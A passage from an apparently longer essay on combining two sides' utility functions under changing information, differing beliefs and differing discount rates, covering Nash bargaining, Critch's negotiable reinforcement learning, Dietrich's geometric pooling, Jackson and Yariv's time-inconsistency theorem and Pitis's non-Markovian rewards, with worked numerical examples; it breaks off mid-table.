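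Stiennon's note to *A fungibility theorem* left this choice of beliefs open. A commenter reasonably concluded that if nobody knows which beliefs to use, we can hardly tell the agent to adopt one set of weights over the other.

How much this matters depends on how surprising the news was. If both sides gave heads a probability p of at least one half when they bargained, the Nash solution gives the U1 side £(150/p − 100) after heads, capped at the full £100.

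| Probability of heads when they bargained | U1 side's money after heads | U2 side's money after heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £100 | £0 |
| 75% | £100 | £0 |
| 90% | £66.67 | £33.33 |
| 100% | £50 | £50 |

The U2 side does best if the two sides bargain after they learn the result of the coin toss, and the U1 side does best if they bargain before. An earlier bargain insures the sides against more kinds of bad luck, but it also rests on beliefs that the agent may since have had good reason to abandon, including plain mistakes about what was possible.

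### Contracts about votes

Another commenter in the 2011 thread distinguished two kinds of contract. The sides can agree to decide everything by a certain utility function, or they can agree to vote yes in some circumstances and no in others. They can renegotiate the second kind, which may change the utility function their votes amount to.

A list of votes covers only the cases on it, so the sides have to talk again when something unexpected happens. With a utility function, they never have occasion to reopen the bargain, because the function ranks every outcome, including those of plans nobody had imagined. If the two firms built their shared machine to maximise a fixed sum of their utilities, it will act on that sum when the plan worth 16 to the first firm and 0 to the second turns up, whatever the second firm thinks.

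The sides could agree to keep the joint plan worth (7, 7) unless both vote to replace it. They would adopt a newly discovered plan worth (9, 8), but the U2 side would veto the one worth (16, 0). The same rule would protect the coin contract, because the winner of the toss would veto any attempt to reopen it.

But vetoes can leave both sides worse off. Suppose a new plan is certain to turn up, and is equally likely to be worth (16, 0) or (0, 16). Under equal weights each side can expect 8 units, whereas the vetoes keep both at 7. If they considered this before seeing the plan, both sides would agree to give up their vetoes, but they would not both agree afterwards.

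### When one side loses its power

The thread's puzzle about Omega is a hard case for the objector's rule. In it, Omega cuts a person's power over their own happiness by a factor of one hundred trillion. If returns are constant and the weights don't change, the whole budget now goes to utilitarian causes. With fixed shares, the person still spends £50 of every £100 on their own happiness, but that £50 buys only what half a trillionth of a pound would have bought before.

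A fresh Nash bargain would also give each side half, because dividing all of egoism's gains by the same number doesn't change which split has the highest product of the two sides' gains. In effect, reopening the bargain multiplies egoism's weight by a hundred trillion, which exactly cancels its loss of power.

The egoist side might have agreed in advance to give up its share in these circumstances, but it would have wanted something in return. If both sides had given Omega's visit a 1% probability, the Nash solution would have given the egoist side about £50.51 if Omega stayed away and nothing if he came. The utilitarian side would have expected £50, the same as from an even split, and the egoist side would have expected the equivalent of £50 instead of £49.50. In the thread's version, however, Omega arrives "completely unexpectedly", so an agent that sticks to its old weights takes away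 the egoist side's share without ever having given it the extra 51p.

Some philosophers would tie the shares to probabilities alone. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe the intuitive appeal of dividing donations in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend each charity in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. If the person followed this principle, the shares would stay at half, because Omega's visit is no evidence against egoism.

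*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) explores a version in which representatives of the theories receive resources in proportion to credence and then bargain with one another. Bargaining would remove most of the waste if Omega's restriction lasted only a year, because the egoist side could lend its £50 to the utilitarian side and get it back when the money was useful to it again. If the restriction is permanent, the utilitarian side has nothing to offer in return, because it can't make the person any happier either.

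## What if the two sides disagree about the facts?

Maximising a weighted sum of two expected utilities is the same as maximising a single utility function only if both expectations use the same probabilities. If two firms share a machine but disagree about how often it will break down, maximising a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities can leave both worse off than another policy would.

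### The cake example

Critch and Russell show this with a robot that will divide a cake between its two owners. Each owner's utility is 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but one is 90% sure it will be red and the other is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each owner gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each owner expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

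A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum can't give both owners 27. The cake's colour doesn't affect how much either owner would enjoy it, so seeing the colour doesn't change how the robot scores its options. If the weights are r for the first owner and 1 − r for the second, giving the first owner everything scores 30r, giving the second everything scores 30(1 − r), and cutting the cake in half scores 20. The robot therefore halves the cake when r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives it all to the same owner whatever its colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 there is a tie, which the robot could break by looking at the colour, but the tie is between halving the cake and giving it all to one particular owner, so the other owner never gets more than 20.

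The better policy is in effect a bet, which Critch and Russell compare to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The bettors may not need the answer for any other decision, but whoever holds the stakes needs it to know whom to pay.

### The theorem

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved a theorem that covers such cases. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some non-negative weights that add up to 1, it maximises

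w1·E1[U1] + w2·E2[U2],

where E1 is an expectation under the first side's probabilities and E2 is one under the second side's. (If a weight is zero, ties need the same care as before.) The proof uses the same separating line as the theorem for shared beliefs, since that argument never required the two axes of the graph to use the same probabilities. Critch assumes that the agent remembers everything it observes, and that each side knows what the other believes and has already learned whatever it wants to from the disagreement.

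The theorem also determines what the agent should do after it has taken some actions *a* and made some observations *o*. Its next action should maximise

w1·P1(o | a)·E1[U1 | o, a] + w2·P2(o | a)·E2[U2 | o, a],

on the assumption that it will follow the same rule later. P1(o | a) is the probability that the first side gave to those observations, given those actions. The agent uses each side's own updated beliefs to judge what is good for that side, and it multiplies each side's weight by the probability which that side gave to what actually happened. If the two sides share their beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed and Harsanyi's weighted sum returns.

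Critch derives this rule by combining the two sides' problems into one. Imagine a hidden coin that lands on 1 with probability w1 and on 2 with probability w2. If it lands on 1, the world works as the first side believes and only U1 matters, and likewise for 2 with the second side and U2. A policy's expected score is then w1·E1[U1] + w2·E2[U2], so the agent can look for the best policy as any Bayesian would. After the agent takes action a and observes o, its probability that the coin landed on 1 becomes, by Bayes' rule, proportional to w1·P1(o | a), which is the first side's new weight.

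### A bet on the rain

Suppose two sides with equal starting weights share £100, which they will spend tomorrow. Each side's utility is the square root of what it gets. The first side thinks the probability of rain is 80%, and the second thinks it is 20%. If it rains, the agent multiplies the first side's weight by 0.8 and the second side's by 0.2, so the weights become 4 to 1. If it stays dry, they become 1 to 4. With square-root utilities, a side with four times the other's weight gets 16/17 of the money.

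| | First side's money | Second side's money |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | £94.12 | £5.88 |
| No rain | £5.88 | £94.12 |

This is the same as giving each side £50 and having each bet £44.12 on the weather at even odds. Each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, so it expects a utility of 0.8 × √94.12 + 0.2 × √5.88, or about 8.25. Without the bet, each side would get 7.07. They don't bet the full £50 because the last few pounds would be worth more to the loser than to the winner.

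If each side repeats its own forecast every day, whatever the weather has been, a second rainy day moves the weights to 16 to 1, while a dry second day makes them equal again. Once there have been ten more rainy days than dry ones, the first side has about a million times the weight of the second.

Critch calls it somewhat counterintuitive that a side's wishes should count for more because it is good at forecasting. The agent shifts the weights this way because both sides preferred the arrangement before they knew the weather, not to reward merit. If the policy left out a bet that both sides wanted, adding the bet would be a Pareto improvement. After rain, the second side has only £5.88 and would like to reopen the deal. Critch and Russell accept that such contracts help only if the parties still honour them once the bets have been settled.

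The sides may also have a reason to lie about their beliefs. If the first side says it thinks rain is 55% likely, and the agent treats both forecasts as honest, the first side gets better odds on the bet. It wins about £38 if it rains and loses about £26 if it doesn't, so by its real beliefs it expects a utility of 8.50 instead of 8.25. The second side expects only 7.66. Critch lists this incentive among the problems the theorem doesn't solve.

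### An experiment on a frozen lake

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tests a simple agent of this kind in a small grid world called FrozenLake. The first side wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The second side wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 20% chance of sending the agent to the wrong square. The researchers computed an approximate policy using 331 possible values of the agent's belief about which side was right.

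In one run the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned and went to goal 1. Each success multiplied the first side's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes raised it about sixfold. In another run the ice was slippery and the first move failed. The first side had given this no chance, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored the weight, so a side that enters such a contract certain of its beliefs risks losing all its influence permanently.

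Desai and colleagues also wanted to know when the losing side would notice it was losing, since it might then be tempted to stop cooperating. At each step they ran 100 simulations under the losing side's beliefs to estimate the reward it would expect. On the firm ice, the second side's estimate stayed high until the agent turned at the ninth frame, then fell sharply. On the slippery ice, the first side's estimate was already low after one move. These runs illustrate the theorem in one small environment, but the losing sides were only simulated and had no way to leave.

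### Why one set of probabilities doesn't satisfy both sides

The agent could instead adopt a single probability of rain and a single utility function, but it would then have to reject some policies that both sides prefer. Suppose each side's utility is the amount of money it receives, and the agent values a pound equally whichever side gets it. One side again puts the chance of rain at 80% and the other at 20%, but they agree about the odds of an ordinary lottery.

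| Option | First side expects | Second side expects |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A: £200 to the first side if it rains, otherwise £100 to the second | £160 | £80 |
| Lottery A: 75% chance of £200 to the first side, otherwise £100 to the second | £150 | £25 |
| Bet B: £100 to the first side if it rains, otherwise £200 to the second | £80 | £160 |
| Lottery B: 25% chance of £100 to the first side, otherwise £200 to the second | £25 | £150 |

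Both sides prefer bet A to lottery A, but the agent can agree only if it thinks rain is more than 75% likely. Both sides also prefer bet B to lottery B, but the agent can agree with that only if it thinks rain is less than 25% likely. No probability meets both conditions. An agent that valued the two sides' money unequally would face the same contradiction with different prizes, unless it ignored one side completely.

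Philippe Mongin proved a general impossibility theorem of this kind in 1995. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) summarises it as showing that a group whose members have different beliefs can't have expected-utility preferences that satisfy the Pareto principle. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser had published a related result in 1979 about groups that combine their members' beliefs and values separately.

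Critch's agent avoids the contradiction because it calculates each side's expected gain using that side's own probabilities. With equal weights, bet A scores 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 80 = 120, against 87.5 for lottery A, and bet B beats lottery B by the same margin. But the agent no longer has a utility function that depends only on who gets the money. If it rains, a pound for the first side counts four times as much as a pound for the second, and if it doesn't, a quarter as much.

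### Spurious agreement

The cake bet looks much worse to anyone who doesn't share the owners' beliefs. If the true probability of a red cake is q, the first owner can expect 30q and the second 30(1 − q), for a total of 30, whereas dividing the cake equally gives them a total of 40. So whatever q is, the bet can't be better than an equal division for both owners, and they both choose it only because at least one of them is badly mistaken about q. At q = 50%, for example, each expects 15 instead of 20.

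Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls agreement of this sort *spurious unanimity* and argues that it has no normative force. In his view, everyone's preferring one option doesn't by itself give an observer a reason to prefer it. The observer also has to consider why they prefer it, and can't accept two reasons that contradict each other, even if each person has a good reason. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

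Mongin's objection is strong when someone else decides for the two sides, as a government does for its citizens, but weaker when nothing can happen without their consent. Critch worries that two nations unable to agree on a policy for a shared AI system will race to build their own. Each nation will judge a proposed policy by its own beliefs, so telling them that their agreement is spurious won't make a policy without the bet more attractive to them.

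In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a weaker Pareto principle, which applies only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the events that matter to the choice. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, report that under this principle the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' functions, and its probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs. Equal weights would put the probability of rain at 50%. The agent would then reject the bet, because it would estimate each side's utility at 6.06 with the bet and 7.07 without it.

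Even this principle can make the agent follow an agreement that would end if the two sides had more information. Pivato and Tchouante describe *complementary ignorance*, in which people agree on a probability only because they know different things. Suppose a coin is under one of three cups. The first side has learned that it isn't under cup 1, and the second that it isn't under cup 3, so both give cup 2 a probability of 50%. Both would rather have £60 for certain than a bet that pays £100 if the coin is under cup 2. Under the restricted principle, the agent should take the £60, even though the two sides' combined knowledge shows that the coin is under cup 2 and the bet would pay £100.

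### Dietrich's rule

Averaging probabilities also conflicts with Bayes' rule. Dietrich shows this with a version of a story by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler about two gentlemen considering a duel. The first will win if he is stronger, and the second will win if he is stronger or has a better weapon. The first values winning at 1 and losing at −5, while the second, who is reckless, values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Both value not duelling at 0. The group's average utility is 0.5 if the first wins and −2 if the second wins.

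The table compares two ways for the group to form its beliefs. The *linear* rule averages the gentlemen's probabilities. The *geometric* rule multiplies their probabilities for each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The last column shows the value of a duel after everyone learns that the second gentleman doesn't have a better weapon.

| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second has better weapon | Value of duel before news | Value of duel after news |
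|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 85% | 5% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Second gentleman | 15% | 15% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Group, linear rule | 50% | 10% | 40% | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Group, geometric rule | 50% | 12% | 37% | −0.74 | 0.01 |

Both gentlemen want to duel from the start, but neither group does, because neither shares either man's confidence. The news should change the linear group's mind, because by its original probabilities the first gentleman is five times as likely to be stronger as the second, which gives a duel without the better weapon a value of about 0.08. But if the group averages the gentlemen's updated probabilities, the ratio falls to 2.6 and the value to −0.19. The group would therefore plan to duel if it received this news, then refuse when the news arrived.

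The geometric group's original plan agrees with its later preference. Bayes' rule removes the states that the news rules out and leaves the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining states unchanged. The first gentleman's ratio is 17 to 1 and the second's is 1 to 1, so the group's ratio is √17 to 1, or about 4.1 to 1, both before and after the news.

Dietrich proves that, when there are at least three possible states, a group that meets four conditions must combine its members' values linearly and their beliefs geometrically. The conditions are that the group maximises expected utility, that it updates by Bayes' rule, that its preferences change continuously with its members' preferences, and that it is indifferent between two options if its members are indifferent and have the same beliefs about everything. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) supports the Bayes' rule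 condition by extending to groups the argument that inconsistent beliefs expose a person to a sure loss.

These approaches give up different premises:

| Approach | Premise it gives up | Weights on U1 and U2 |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | The agent's values don't depend on whose forecasts come true | Shift with the evidence |
| Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler | The agent respects every shared preference, including those that rest on conflicting beliefs | Fixed in a given case |
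| Dietrich | The agent respects shared preferences even when the sides' beliefs differ | Unaffected by changes in belief |

Dietrich's rule solves the three-cup problem, because cup 2 is the only cup to which both sides give a positive probability. But it also lets either side rule out a possibility by giving it zero probability. On the frozen lake, the first side was certain that no move would fail. A geometric agent would be certain of this too, however strongly the second side disagreed, and would have no way to update when it slipped.

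The rule's result also depends on how finely the agent describes the world. Suppose the agent at first distinguishes only wet days from dry ones, then divides dry days into cloudy and sunny. The first side gives rain, cloud and sun probabilities of 80%, 18% and 2%, while the second gives them 20%, 8% and 72%. With equal weights, the division raises the geometric probability of rain from 50% to 62.5%, although neither side has changed its forecast of rain. The linear rule gives 50% in both cases. Dietrich acknowledges this advantage of the linear rule but replies that people often change their probabilities when they start to distinguish more possibilities, so linear averages may not be stable in practice either.

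Pivato and Tchouante object to settling values and beliefs with one theorem, because how much each side should count is an ethical question, while the probability of rain is a question about evidence. The best way to combine forecasts may also vary from case to case. They derive a weighted sum of utilities from choices where people with very different beliefs would almost agree about the odds, such as bets on a distant decimal digit of some unknown quantity. This leaves the agent free to form its beliefs by some other method. For example, the two sides could use such bets to settle their weights and then ask a meteorologist about the rain.

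### Can one person's two sides hold different beliefs?

Alice has one body of evidence, and neither of her utility functions implies anything about the weather. If she thinks rain is 50% likely, she uses that probability whether she is thinking about her dinner or about children with malaria. Her two sides therefore share the same beliefs, so seeing rain should not change their weights and make her more selfish.

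Alice could pretend that her two sides disagree, but she would gain little. Suppose one side thinks the chance of rain is 80%, the other thinks it is 20%, and each plans alone. A bookmaker could sell the first side a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and the second a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't, for 70p each. Each side would expect to make 10p, but Alice would pay £1.40 and get back £1. A policy that was Pareto-optimal by the sides' own beliefs would avoid the bookmaker, since the sides could bet with each other instead, each staking 50p. Alice would then lose nothing overall, but she would still be moving money between her dinner and the charity based on forecasts she doesn't believe.

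Real disagreement is more likely in a foundation that has separate staff for each worldview. The team that works on farmed animals may expect new laws to pass, while the team that works on human health does not. If they disagree because they have seen different evidence, they can share it. Critch points out that two owners of a machine might have to give something up for such information, perhaps some of their weight, but a foundation can tell its teams to talk to each other. Any disagreement that remains is between the staff, and the trustees still need to decide what they themselves believe.

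A single person's weights can also change with the evidence because some facts may bear on which moral theory is right. Suppose Alice gives her two theories equal probability and thinks that people who reflect carefully are likely to arrive at the true one. She gives a panel of thoughtful people an 80% chance of endorsing the second theory if it is true, and a 20% chance if the first is true. If the panel endorses the second theory, her probabilities become 4 to 1 in its favour. The arithmetic is the same as for the rain, but here the weights change because Alice updated a single set of beliefs about theories and facts together, not because someone won a bet.

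Critch suggests that the two processes might be hard to tell apart from the inside. Many people feel they can discover answers to moral questions by observing the world. If a person were unknowingly following a Pareto-optimal compromise between several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, a shift of weight towards one outlook might feel like "finding an answer". Critch offers this as an interpretation of the mathematics and gives no evidence that people work this way.

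## What if the two sides discount the future at different rates?

Two sides that agree about the facts can disagree about how long to wait for a benefit. A *discount factor* is the number by which a side multiplies the value of a benefit for each year of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a benefit worth 10 now is worth 9 if it comes in one year and 8.1 if it comes in two. A side that always uses the same factor never changes its mind about a plan just because time has passed, but an agent that adds together the discounted values of two sides with different factors can.

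Suppose the two sides own a wood. They can fell it after one year, when it is worth 10 units to each side, or after two years, when it is worth 14. The patient side has a discount factor of 0.9 and the impatient side a factor of 0.5. The agent gives each side a weight of one half.

| | Fell in year 1 | Fell in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient side, today | 9 | 11.34 |
| Impatient side, today | 5 | 3.5 |
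| Equal weights, today | 7 | 7.42 |
| Patient side, a year later | 10 | 12.6 |
| Impatient side, a year later | 10 | 7 |
| Equal weights, a year later | 10 | 9.8 |

Today the agent plans to wait until year 2, but when year 1 comes, it fells the wood. The patient side still favors waiting and the impatient side still favors felling in year 1. But both dates are now a year closer, which has doubled the impatient side's loss from waiting, from 1.5 units to 3, while the patient side's gain has grown only from 2.34 to 2.6.

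### Carrying the weights forward

The plan fails because the agent goes back to equal weights in year 1. If it instead multiplies each side's weight by that side's discount factor as the year passes, the weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, which is 9/14 and 5/14 when they are scaled to sum to 1. Waiting then scores 9/14 × 12.6 + 5/14 × 7 = 10.6, against 10 for felling, so the agent keeps to its plan.

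The same adjustment protects any other plan. Today, the agent multiplies a patient-side benefit that arrives t years after year 1 by w × 0.9^(t+1), where w is the patient side's weight. If it has reduced that weight to 0.9w by year 1, it will then multiply the benefit by (0.9w) × 0.9^t, which is the same amount.

The agent would reach the same weights if the sides disagreed about a risk. Suppose the patient side thinks fire has a 10% chance of destroying the wood each year, and the impatient side thinks the chance is 50%. A year without a fire is then evidence for the patient side's forecast, and Critch's rule for sides with different beliefs changes the ratio of the weights to 0.9 to 0.5.

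The drawback of carrying the weights forward is that the patient side gains power over time. Its relative weight grows by a factor of 1.8 a year, reaching 19 to 1 after five years and 357 to 1 after ten. This happens much more slowly when the discount factors are close. With factors of 0.97 and 0.95, the ratio is only 2.8 to 1 after fifty years.

The impatient side can benefit from this arrangement if it gets enough early on. Suppose the sides share £100 a year, starting now, and each side's benefit in a year is the amount it spends that year. A pound every year is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to the patient side and 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 to the impatient side.

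| Policy | Patient side | Impatient side |
|---|---|---|
| £50 to each side every year | 500 | 100 |
| £100 now and £20 next year to the impatient side, the rest to the patient side | 882 | 110 |

Fixed shares never cause a reversal, because each side follows its own plan, but here they waste a great deal. The second policy maximises a weighted sum in which the impatient side starts with 1.8 times the patient side's weight. The agent carries the weights forward, and by next year they are equal, so any division of that year's money is optimal. If the agent instead reset the ratio to 1.8 to 1 every year, the impatient side would always get the whole budget, and the patient side would be much worse off than with fixed shares.

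### How a trader could profit

A reversal of plans also makes the agent exploitable. Suppose the agent has a ticket worth 10 units to each side in year 1, and a trader has one worth 14 to each side in year 2. The trader offers to swap them today for a fee of 0.3 units from each side. With equal weights, the agent accepts, because after discounting, the trader's ticket is worth 7.42 and its own is worth 7, a difference larger than the fee. In year 1 the trader offers to swap the tickets back for another 0.1 units from each side. If the agent has returned to equal weights, it accepts again, because its original ticket is now worth 10 and the one it holds is worth 9.8. The agent ends up with its original ticket after paying two fees, so both sides are worse off than if it had refused both offers.

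An agent that could predict the second swap would refuse the first, since it would be paying 0.3 units for nothing. The trader would earn nothing, but the agent would be left with 10 units in year 1 when it would prefer 14 in year 2. It would therefore pay up to 0.42 units today for a way to prevent the second swap, such as giving the later ticket to a trustee instructed not to sell it.

Carrying the weights forward protects the agent without a trustee. In year 1 the later ticket scores 10.6 and swapping back scores 9.9, so the agent declines. It has still paid the first fee, but it got something it values more in return. The agent can also respond to news. If the later ticket turned out to be worth only 12 units, it would score about 9.1 and the agent would swap back, whereas a trustee with fixed instructions would keep the ticket.

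### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

The agent could try to avoid reversals by using a single discount factor between those of the two sides. This works for the wood. With a factor of 0.75, waiting scores 7.9 against 7.5 when judged today, and 10.5 against 10 when judged a year later. But it can fail when benefits arrive at several dates. Suppose the agent uses a factor of 0.7 and can make a change that gives both sides 48 more units now, 140 fewer in one year and 100 more in two.

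| Discount factor | Now | In one year | In two years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (patient side) | 48 | −126 | 81 | 3 |
| 0.5 (impatient side) | 48 | −70 | 25 | 3 |
| 0.7 (agent) | 48 | −98 | 49 | −1 |

Both sides want the change, but the agent rejects it. For a discount factor d, the change is worth 100(d − 0.6)(d − 0.8), which is negative only when d is between 0.6 and 0.8. If the agent has any other factor between those of the two sides, different numbers produce the same conflict. An agent with a factor outside the two sides' range can also go against both of them. With a factor of 0.95, it would choose 100 units in one year over 92 now, though both sides would rather have the 92.

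The economists Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, turned this kind of conflict into a general theorem. It has four premises:

- Each member of a group evaluates a shared stream of outcomes by a discounted sum, with a constant discount factor and a smooth, increasing utility function for each period.
- The group ranks streams by a smooth utility function of its own.
- If every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
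- The group's ranking of two streams does not change if the same outcome is added at the start of both and everything else moves back one period. Nor does it depend on periods in which the two streams are identical.

The group must then use the discount factor of one of its members and ignore everyone whose factor is different. If no two members share a factor, that one member is a dictator. The proof uses a 1960 result by Tjalling Koopmans, which shows that the fourth premise forces the group to use a single discount factor. Jackson and Yariv then rule out every factor that doesn't belong to a member by constructing changes like the one in the table. The published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), concludes that every Pareto-efficient and non-dictatorial way of combining utility functions is time-inconsistent.

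A weighted sum gives some weight to both sides, so it must violate the fourth premise. Jackson and Yariv show that it always does so through *present bias*: the group is less patient about immediate benefits than about distant ones. With equal weights on factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the agent multiplies a benefit by 0.70 for a delay from now to year 1, by 0.76 for a delay from year 1 to year 2, and by 0.81 for the year after that. The multiplier approaches 0.9 because the impatient side cares less and less about distant years. Waiting for the wood is worthwhile when the multiplier is above 10/14, or about 0.71. Today, the agent therefore judges the delay from year 1 to year 2 worthwhile, but once year 1 arrives it no longer does, because the multiplier for that delay is then 0.70.

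If a large group has discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's total utility weights a benefit t years away by 1/(1 + t). This is *hyperbolic discounting*, a common model of impulsive behaviour. Jackson and Yariv suggest that a person who seems inconsistent may be balancing several motives that are each consistent.

With three or more sides, voting creates a different problem. In one of their examples, three members with discount factors of 0, ½ and 1 vote on three streams.

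| Stream | Factor 0 | Factor ½ | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 175 | 300 |
| Y: 101, 94, 106 | 101 | 174.5 | 301 |
| Z: 102, 94, 103 | 102 | 174.75 | 299 |

If the theories in a moral parliament discount the future differently, deciding between each pair of options by majority vote could produce a cycle. One majority could prefer option Y to X, another Z to Y, and a third X to Z.

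### Millner and Heal's reply

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that the fourth premise demands more than consistency. They separate three properties:

- *Time consistency* (another name for dynamic consistency): the agent still prefers today's plan tomorrow.
- *Time invariance*: the agent ranks future streams in the same way at every date.
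- *Stationarity*: the agent's ranking today of two future streams stays the same if both are postponed by a year.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's premise combines the first two, but a weighted sum of the two sides' utilities can't be stationary if their discount factors differ. The owners of the wood, for example, prefer 14 units in two years to 10 in one, but would take 10 now over 14 in one year. Their agent must therefore also give up either time consistency or time invariance. If it returns to equal weights every year, it treats all dates alike but reverses its plans. It can keep its plans by carrying the weights forward, but then it treats year 1 differently from today.

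Millner and Heal claimed that a weighted sum is time-consistent if and only if the agent carries its weights forward in this way. Ma (2023), in a correction to *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, used an example to show that the condition is sufficient, but necessary only under a further assumption. For the wood, weights in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5 in year 1 are still the only ones that preserve today's ranking of every possible stream, although any weight above about 54% on the patient side would preserve the decision to wait.

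We can also describe the shifting weights as fixed. Suppose the agent measures each side's utility over its whole life, discounted back to the starting date, and always adds these totals with the original weights. The past is the same under every available option, so only the future affects the comparison, and that part of the sum is the one with carried-forward weights. The agent therefore has a single utility function, as the earlier theorems require, and follows the 2011 objector's rule that the weights should never change, but its utility function refers to a particular starting date.

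That starting date can matter a lot. In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, an earlier version of their paper, Millner and Heal (2016) imagine identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner gives each of them half. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner returning after those ten years would ignore the past and take some of Bertha's savings to make the twins equal again. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair to Bertha. They think time invariance more plausibly describes a country that discovers oil, because each generation will decide afresh how much to extract, whatever earlier generations wanted.

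A person with two sides is more like the twins, since both sides are there throughout. But she may have no event like the inheritance to fix when she starts counting. If her sides have yearly discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and had equal weights ten years ago, the patient side now has 357 times the weight of the other, but if she starts counting today, the weights are equal.

There is some evidence that real households behave as though they carry weights forward. Millner and Heal discuss a 2014 study by Abi Adams and colleagues, who strongly rejected the hypothesis that households' consumption fits a single discount factor and fixed weights. The same data considerably supported a model in which household members have different discount factors and the weights shift in the time-consistent way.

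### The laboratory study

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose for a group whose members discount differently. Sixty people at a UCLA laboratory each made 38 choices between two ways of paying a group of three. Their choices determined other participants' pay but not their own.

The experiment used tokens of three colours to represent three periods, so nobody had to wait for money. Each group member's discount factor set the rate at which tokens converted into money for that member. A member with a factor of 0.9 would get 1 cent for a first-period token, 0.9 cents for a second-period token and 0.81 cents for a third-period token. Participants in the main sessions saw only the resulting payments. Separate sessions showed participants the tokens and discount factors, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main sessions.

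One pair of choices involved members with factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and a third member who received 80 cents whatever happened.

| Option | Factor 0.2 | Factor 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: 105 tokens in period 1 | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| First choice: 160 tokens in period 2 | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| Second choice: 105 tokens in period 2 | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| Second choice: 160 tokens in period 3 | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

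The second choice is the first one postponed by a period. More than a third of the participants took the 105 tokens in the first choice and the 160 in the second, as anyone maximising the total would. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) used several such pairs to classify three quarters of the participants as present-biased and fewer than 2% (a single person) as time-consistent. About a third acted as though they cared only about the total, while the others also cared, to varying degrees, about how equally it was shared.

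Millner and Heal object that these choices test stationarity, not time consistency. To test time consistency, the experimenters would have had to pay out the first period of a plan the participants had chosen, and then ask whether they wanted to continue it. Participants in the main sessions also didn't need to think about time, since they were comparing sums of money for three people. The study is stronger evidence that people give weight to totals when choosing for others than that they abandon their plans.

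### Artificial agents with several objectives

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system to maximise a discounted total of numerical rewards. Researchers usually assume that these rewards are *Markovian*, meaning they depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that this assumption can fail when an agent combines objectives with different discount factors.

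In his main example, an agent chooses between work and play in every period. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to start working tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same rewards, so it plays again, and it ends up following the plan it originally ranked last of the four.

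Pitis proves that this difficulty is general. He keeps the premises of Harsanyi's theorem, including Pareto Indifference, and adds that the agent and each of its objectives must be dynamically consistent. He also assumes that the objectives may have any discount factors and that each can affect the agent's preferences. No agent with Markovian rewards can meet all these conditions. Suppose two policies are equally good for the first objective but not for the second. The agent's preference between them then depends only on the second objective, so the agent must discount at the second objective's rate. The same argument with the objectives swapped shows that it must also discount at the first objective's rate, which is impossible if the two rates differ.

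The agent needs some memory, but not of its whole history. Pitis adds one number for each objective, which records how far that objective's weight has shifted. After one period of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Another period of play is then worth 0.25 and a period of work 0.27, so the agent starts working and never stops.

Pitis doesn't think an agent should always follow such a plan forever. Under dynamic consistency, the first period's preferences determine everything that comes later, and he argues that people today shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences. He suggests resetting the weights after a fixed number of periods. According to the first period's preferences, playing once and then working for 30 periods is already better than always working, whatever the agent does afterwards.

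Pitis prefers a compromise called *historical discounting*, in which the agent mixes its carried-forward weights with its current ones at every step. A number η between 0 and 1 sets the share of the carried-forward weights. To test it, he changed the example so that over the first ten periods the agent gradually stops caring about immediate play and comes to value an occasional break.

| η | What the agent does | Value by the first period's standard |
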